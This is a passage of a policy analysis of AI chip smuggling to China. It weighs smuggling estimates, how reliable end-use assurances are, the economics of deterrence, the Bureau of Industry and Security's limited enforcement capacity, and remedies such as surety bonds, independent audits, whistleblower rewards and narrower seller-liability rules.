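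Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In the Epoch AI analysis *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the mismatch well. A smuggler has reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but less reason to deceive Chinese customs, since China does not ban the chips.

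The prices in Epoch AI's case list work out at about $17,700 per H100-equivalent for Super Micro and $25,000 for one of the Singapore entries. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. But some of the servers may have held no AI chips. China also generally records imports by where they were made, so a server built in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore could widen the gap without any smuggling.

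The most recent estimate combines smuggled chips with remotely accessed ones. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026), who also worked on the CNAS estimate, wrote in November that the two together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar share, 52%, but more than two-thirds of that is remote access.

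### Whether smuggling defeats the controls

CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls. Its median estimates for 2024 were modest, with smuggled chips making up about 10% of the capacity China acquired that year for training AI models and 6% of what it acquired for running them. Two other estimates support the conclusion more strongly. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up a third of China's total computing capacity by the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk found that China obtained about as much foreign computing capacity by smuggling (452,000 H100-equivalents) as by lawful purchase (460,000).

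A small share can also matter a lot. Unemployment Labs estimated that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on at most 2,500 Blackwell chips, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 would be enough for more than 40 such projects at once.

The opposing argument is that the controls still greatly limit how much China can get. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the world's stock, roughly what one American company, xAI, had at the time. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware. That is fair as a share of the world's chips, but smuggled chips are a third of China's stock because China has only about a tenth of the world's capacity.

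The controls reduced how much computing power China got from its lawful chip purchases. Epoch AI says China spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $17,700 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the same money would have bought 720,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents of unrestricted chips, at least 500,000 more than China got. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably also have spent more. Smuggled chips are more expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that they resell for up to twice what server makers charge.

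This comparison somewhat overstates the loss. H100-equivalents measure raw calculation speed, but the H20 also has fast memory, which makes it much better at running trained models than you would expect from its H100-equivalent rating. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that work. Rating the H20 higher would reduce both the estimated loss from the controls and the estimated share of China's capacity that was smuggled.

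The evidence suggests that the controls limit how many chips China gets much better than they deny it access to them. At any total in Epoch AI's range, Chinese laboratories could get enough American chips to train a leading model, so the controls have failed if they were meant to prevent that. They have held up so far if the aim was to keep China's overall capacity far below the rest of the world's. Even with 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents, China would have had only about a seventh of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

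## How far an end-use assurance can be relied on

Even Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling, 290,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, implies that sellers accepted a great many false assurances. A seller usually has to decide on an order before anyone has visited the site or counted the chips, so it matters how much a signed statement should change the seller's mind. The cases support a sceptical argument:

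1. Buyers have repeatedly given false assurances about AI chips.
2. Sellers often accepted them.
3. When a false assurance came to light, the evidence usually came from outside the document.
4. An assurance that nobody has checked therefore says little about whether the buyer is honest.

### Testing the argument

The guilty pleas alone show that false assurances were used in more than one scheme. Hsu and Hao Global admitted their part in a scheme that misstated who would receive the chips, Sun admitted conspiring to defraud the United States, and one of the Tampa defendants has also pleaded guilty. Even if every contested charge failed, it would still be accurate to say that false assurances were used repeatedly, though only in a handful of schemes.

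Sellers have often accepted false assurances in the known cases, but nobody can calculate a rate from those cases. Although most of the orders in the criminal cases went through, those cases overrepresent the assurances that sellers accepted.

The claim about outside evidence is also tentative, because public accounts do not show how investigators first learned of most of the schemes. They do show what contradicted the assurances: an empty address in Singapore, wire transfers from China, a customs inspection in Taiwan, and a Thai end user that the chip maker could not verify. No seller in these cases exposed a false end user just by reading the certificate. Janford comes closest to an exception, because its name alone was a reason for doubt.

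The conclusion would hold even without some of this evidence, because it requires only that front companies sign about as readily as honest buyers. They have good reason to sign, since doing so is easy and refusing would probably lose them the order.

An end-use certificate is still useful. It makes a buyer who lies liable, and in Singapore it may be the main evidence of fraud. It also gives the seller an address, an owner and an installation site to check, so a detailed certificate is more useful than a vague one, even though a front company will sign either.

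### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a buyer who has passed a check is a front. In a group of 1,000 buyers, assume that 50 (5%) are fronts, since nobody has measured the true share. If all 950 honest buyers and 49 of the fronts (98%) sign the certificate, then 49 of the 999 signers are fronts. A signature therefore lowers the chance that a buyer is a front from 5% to 4.9%.

Suppose the seller inspects every buyer who signed, and the inspection catches half the fronts and passes all the honest buyers. On average, 24.5 of the remaining 974.5 buyers are fronts, or 2.5%. Inspection without the signature would have lowered the share of fronts from 5% to 2.6%.

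A check is informative to the extent that front companies fail it more often than honest buyers do. Three independent checks that each caught half the fronts would together miss 12.5% of them. Real checks are seldom independent, because a smuggler who can defeat one can often defeat others. In the Super Micro case, the same group allegedly arranged both the false leases and the dummy servers.

Counting buyers also understates the problem, because one front's orders can equal those of many honest companies combined. The last column shows the result if each front orders ten times as many chips as an honest buyer.

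| Stage | Fronts as a share of buyers | Fronts' share of chips ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 5.0% | 34.5% |
| After signing | 4.9% | 34.0% |
| After signing and inspection | 2.5% | 20.5% |

Real orders can be more lopsided than this. Company-1 allegedly accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue over two years. If Super Micro had 1,000 customers and Company-1 was the only front, fronts would have made up just 0.1% of its customers. A seller that can inspect only a few sites should therefore choose them by the number of chips rather than at random from a customer list.

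Honest buyers can also fail inspections, for example because their servers are in storage or their paperwork is disorganized. If 5% of honest buyers failed the inspection in the example, that would be about 47 companies, along with 24 or 25 fronts. About two-thirds of the failures would be honest companies, so a failed inspection justifies holding the order and asking questions but doesn't prove smuggling.

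### What the criminal cases leave out

Prosecutions cannot show what share of all end-use assurances are false, because they select for assurances that failed. A data centre company in Malaysia that buys 500 servers, installs them and runs them for five years will never appear in an indictment, and neither will a front that nobody catches. The court record could therefore overstate or understate how common false assurances are.

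Most of the charges have also not been tried. Acquittals would weaken the evidence that front companies are common or large. They would have little effect on the value of an unchecked certificate, because signing one would be just as easy.

Cases against some buyers also don't prove that others are dishonest. In the example, a buyer who signs has a 95% chance of being honest, so a seller who refused everyone would turn away 19 honest companies for each front company. The seller should revise its estimate based on evidence about the order, such as who is paying and whether the building has enough power to run the chips.

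Results from official end-use checks are the closest thing to a base rate for how often end-use assurances hold. BIS rates a check favourable if the user is complying, unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, and unverified if the officer could not complete it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them (80%) favourable, 38 (6%) unfavourable and 94 (14%) unverified.

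The State Department runs similar checks on arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that 27% of the more than 350 cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable. The difference from BIS's rate is smaller than it looks, because the State Department's most common reason for an unfavourable finding was refusal to cooperate, which BIS would normally rate as unverified. BIS's unfavourable and unverified checks together make up 20% of its total.

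Neither figure should replace the 5% in the example. Both concern other goods, and officials picked most of the cases because something looked risky, which makes the failure rate higher than it would be among ordinary buyers. Staged inspections lower the rate, because an inspector who is deceived gives a favourable rating. BIS's selection was also inconsistent. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months while another went back five years, and most of those interviewed did not say whether they used the bureau's targeting guidelines.

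An unverified result can also be caused by bad scheduling. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, told senators that the bureau had added 63 parties to its Unverified List in 2023 after end-use checks. Thirty-one of them were in China and were listed because nobody had scheduled their checks in time.

A random sample of AI chip buyers would answer most of these objections. If about 5% were fronts, checking about 460 buyers would measure the rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is a quarter of the 1,840 end-use checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed worldwide in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A second sample, drawn from chip serial numbers instead of company names, would estimate the share of chips that had gone missing. BIS would need to use power-on tests in both samples, because otherwise it would miss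 fronts that staged their sites convincingly.

A 2025 law already requires BIS to report each year on end-use checks and certain licence applications involving companies on the Entity List and the Military End User List, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). Those reports should be useful, but less so for detecting front companies, which smugglers use because they are not on a list.

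### Whether a false assurance pays

Suppose a front company buys a server for $280,000, the price Earthmade allegedly paid, and resells it in China at a profit. Suppose also that if the authorities catch the company, it loses the profit and pays the maximum civil fine of twice the server's value. The table shows how high the chance of being caught and fined must be before smuggling stops being worthwhile.

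| Markup in China | Profit per server | Break-even chance of the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $19,600 | 3.4% |
| 50% | $140,000 | 20% |
| 100% | $280,000 | 33% |

The 7% markup comes from comparing Earthmade's price with asking prices in China in 2024, and the 100% markup is the top of Epoch AI's estimate. Smugglers must pay brokers and shippers, so their profit is lower than the markup. Kelly, a defendant in the Atlanta case, allegedly called the business "lucrative" in messages, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026).

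Smugglers who are discovered may not pay a fine. Chang and Shao are fugitives, and Hao Global had almost no assets. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is discovered. If the government could collect from only half of those smugglers, and collected half the maximum fine from each, a smuggler would have a 12.5% chance of paying a fine equal to the server's price. Smuggling would then be profitable on average at any markup above about 14%.

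Prison is a stronger deterrent for people within reach of U.S. courts. The only sentence reported so far in what appears to be one of the AI chip cases was a year and a day. BIS's 65 convictions in fiscal 2025 brought an average of about 41 months in prison (2,668 months in total), but they include a cocaine conspiracy with a 16-year sentence, so the average is a poor guide to what a chip smuggler can expect.

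Punishment is also slow. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened during the audit period. A smuggler can sell a server in weeks and dissolve the company long before BIS closes a case.

David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has said that the law's financial penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* compares the civil maximum, about $374,000 or twice the transaction's value, with up to $1.2 million per violation for military exports. Raising the fixed amount would make little difference to large chip orders, because twice the value of three $280,000 servers is already $1.68 million. A better chance of catching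 smugglers and collecting the fines would matter more.

BIS's recent penalties may have led established companies to take export controls more seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that too many businesses had seen the controls as "a cost of doing business", and Torres Trade Law notes that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Cadence's $95 million settlement accounted for much of that increase and almost nine-tenths of the $108 million in civil penalties. A shell company set up for one order has much less to lose from such a penalty than a large software company that wants to keep exporting.

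### What BIS can check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected 174 of almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. Most exports are harmless and BIS concentrates on risky ones, so an AI server should be more likely than average to be checked. But many smuggled servers went to Malaysia or Singapore first, so these figures would not include them.

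BIS did not always complete the checks. Of the 642 it approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 remained open in its records, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. For 13 checks with unsatisfactory results, specialists had not put the Chinese parties on BIS's internal watch list, so later licence applications involving them would not have received extra screening. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and has since acted on the 13 cases.

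A small overseas staff does most end-use checks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places abroad before its latest expansion. Export control officers did about 88% of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025. If there were still 11 of them, each did an average of almost 150 checks, or about three a week, across all kinds of controlled exports. An officer on that schedule would struggle to test a random sample of servers in a large data centre.

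According to GAO, Congress's audit office, BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million, and its funded positions increased from 403 to 585. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Export enforcement received $87 million in fiscal 2025, which would buy about 310 servers at Earthmade's price.

The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, more than twice the 2024 level. Mondaq reports that the request includes 40 more export control officers abroad. BIS recently had 11. Avellar and Grunewald still think the request would not fully close the resource gap. Ford (2026), a trade consultant, quotes Kessler as telling Congress that enforcement resources need to be "orders of magnitude larger". No plausible budget would let BIS inspect every large buyer, so companies will have to do or pay for much of the checking.

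### Who should pay for better checks

Companies have little private incentive to make these checks. The Earthmade indictment includes an order for 27 servers worth $7.6 million. If there is a 4.9% chance that the buyer is a front, the expected value of diverted servers is about $370,000. A $20,000 visit that caught half of all fronts would prevent about $186,000 of that, so the public would benefit far more than the visit costs. But the seller gets paid even if the servers go to China, so unless it expects a penalty, the visit only adds expense and puts the sale at risk.

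One remedy is to allow sales only to operators the government has approved in advance. BIS already does something similar with its validated end-user programme for data centres and its November 2026 exemption for U.S.-headquartered buyers. An approved list would reduce the number of companies to watch and let BIS demand inventory records from all of them. New and small companies would suffer most, because they would have to win approval or wait for a licence, which took BIS an average of 62 days to process in 2025.

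Approval is also reliable only if the test for it is strict. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly incorporated Singapore company. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A government list with an equally loose test would give sellers false confidence.

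Industry has fought broad controls of this kind before. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted buyers worldwide into tiers, after companies and U.S. allies protested. Their concern was reasonable, because buyers who face long delays for American chips may choose a non-U.S. supplier and stay with it.

Independent auditors would keep more of the market open. Avellar and Grunewald favour them because using them could allow more checks without a comparable increase in government staff. If an audit cost $50,000, it would add 0.7% to the price of the $7.6 million order but 18% to that of a single server, so exempting orders below a set size would spare small buyers this expense.

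Auditors would need to be sceptical of their hosts as well as the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald note that during the official inspection in the Super Micro case, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Nobody has field-tested Avellar and Grunewald's own judgements of how well each method works. BIS could test the auditors by sending some of them to a site it had stocked with replicas, without telling them.

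A surety bond would put the money within reach before anything went wrong. The buyer would pay an insurer to guarantee a sum, and the insurer would have to pay it to the U.S. government if the buyer could not produce the chips when asked. The government would not need to extradite anyone or prove willfulness to collect. The insurer would have its own money at stake, which would give it a reason the seller lacks to investigate the buyer. ZTE's $400 million escrow account worked similarly.

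The bond would have to be large. If a smuggler expected a 50% markup and a 50% chance that a check would find the chips missing, a bond equal to the full purchase price would only cancel the expected profit. At a 2% annual premium, such a bond would cost an honest buyer of the 27 servers about $152,000 a year. Insurers would probably demand collateral from young companies and might refuse to cover whole countries. A state-funded buyer might also treat a forfeited bond as part of the price, especially since some customers in China already pay up to double.

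Rewards for whistleblowers would place almost no burden on honest buyers. Large schemes involve many people who may know that something is wrong. Staging thousands of dummy servers, for example, takes warehouse workers, drivers and clerks. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases over $1 million. On the same terms, a tip about a $50 million diversion could earn $10 million to $30 million if the government collected the maximum civil fine. The government often would not collect that much, so Congress would need to fund some rewards separately. BIS would also need staff to sort good tips from malicious ones, particularly those from competitors.

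The most contentious option is to make sellers liable for diversion they did not know about, which would go beyond the current "knowledge" standard. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia's defence in the Megaspeed affair is that it did not know, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. If liability depends on such letters, a company's lawyers may prefer not to ask questions, because they would have to keep the answers on file. The ban on self-blinding discourages this, but prosecutors have to prove that the company deliberately avoided knowing.

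Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His explanation has some merit, because Nvidia cannot search a reseller's warehouse in a country where it has no legal powers. A rule that punished Nvidia for every missing chip would make it avoid whole regions. Much milder licence rules reportedly led it to pause server shipments to four countries in November 2026, which hurt honest data centres there.

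The objection is weaker for direct customers and certified partners such as Megaspeed. McGuire sees the Megaspeed affair as evidence of the risk of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". According to Hendrix, Senator Tim Scott asked at the December hearing whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Addressing these concerns would not require holding sellers responsible for every later owner.

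A narrower rule would hold the seller liable for diversion by a large direct customer unless it could prove that it had confirmed the site's power supply with the utility, traced the payment to its source, and commissioned an independent power-on inspection after delivery. C4ADS similarly calls for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification" and for companies to treat compliance as a continuing duty. Sellers would know in advance what they had to do, and failing to ask would no longer be a defence. The rule would still miss diversion by small resellers several sales down the chain, where bonds and informants are more promising. Sellers might also do the checks mechanically, so BIS would have to revise them as smugglers learned to pass them.
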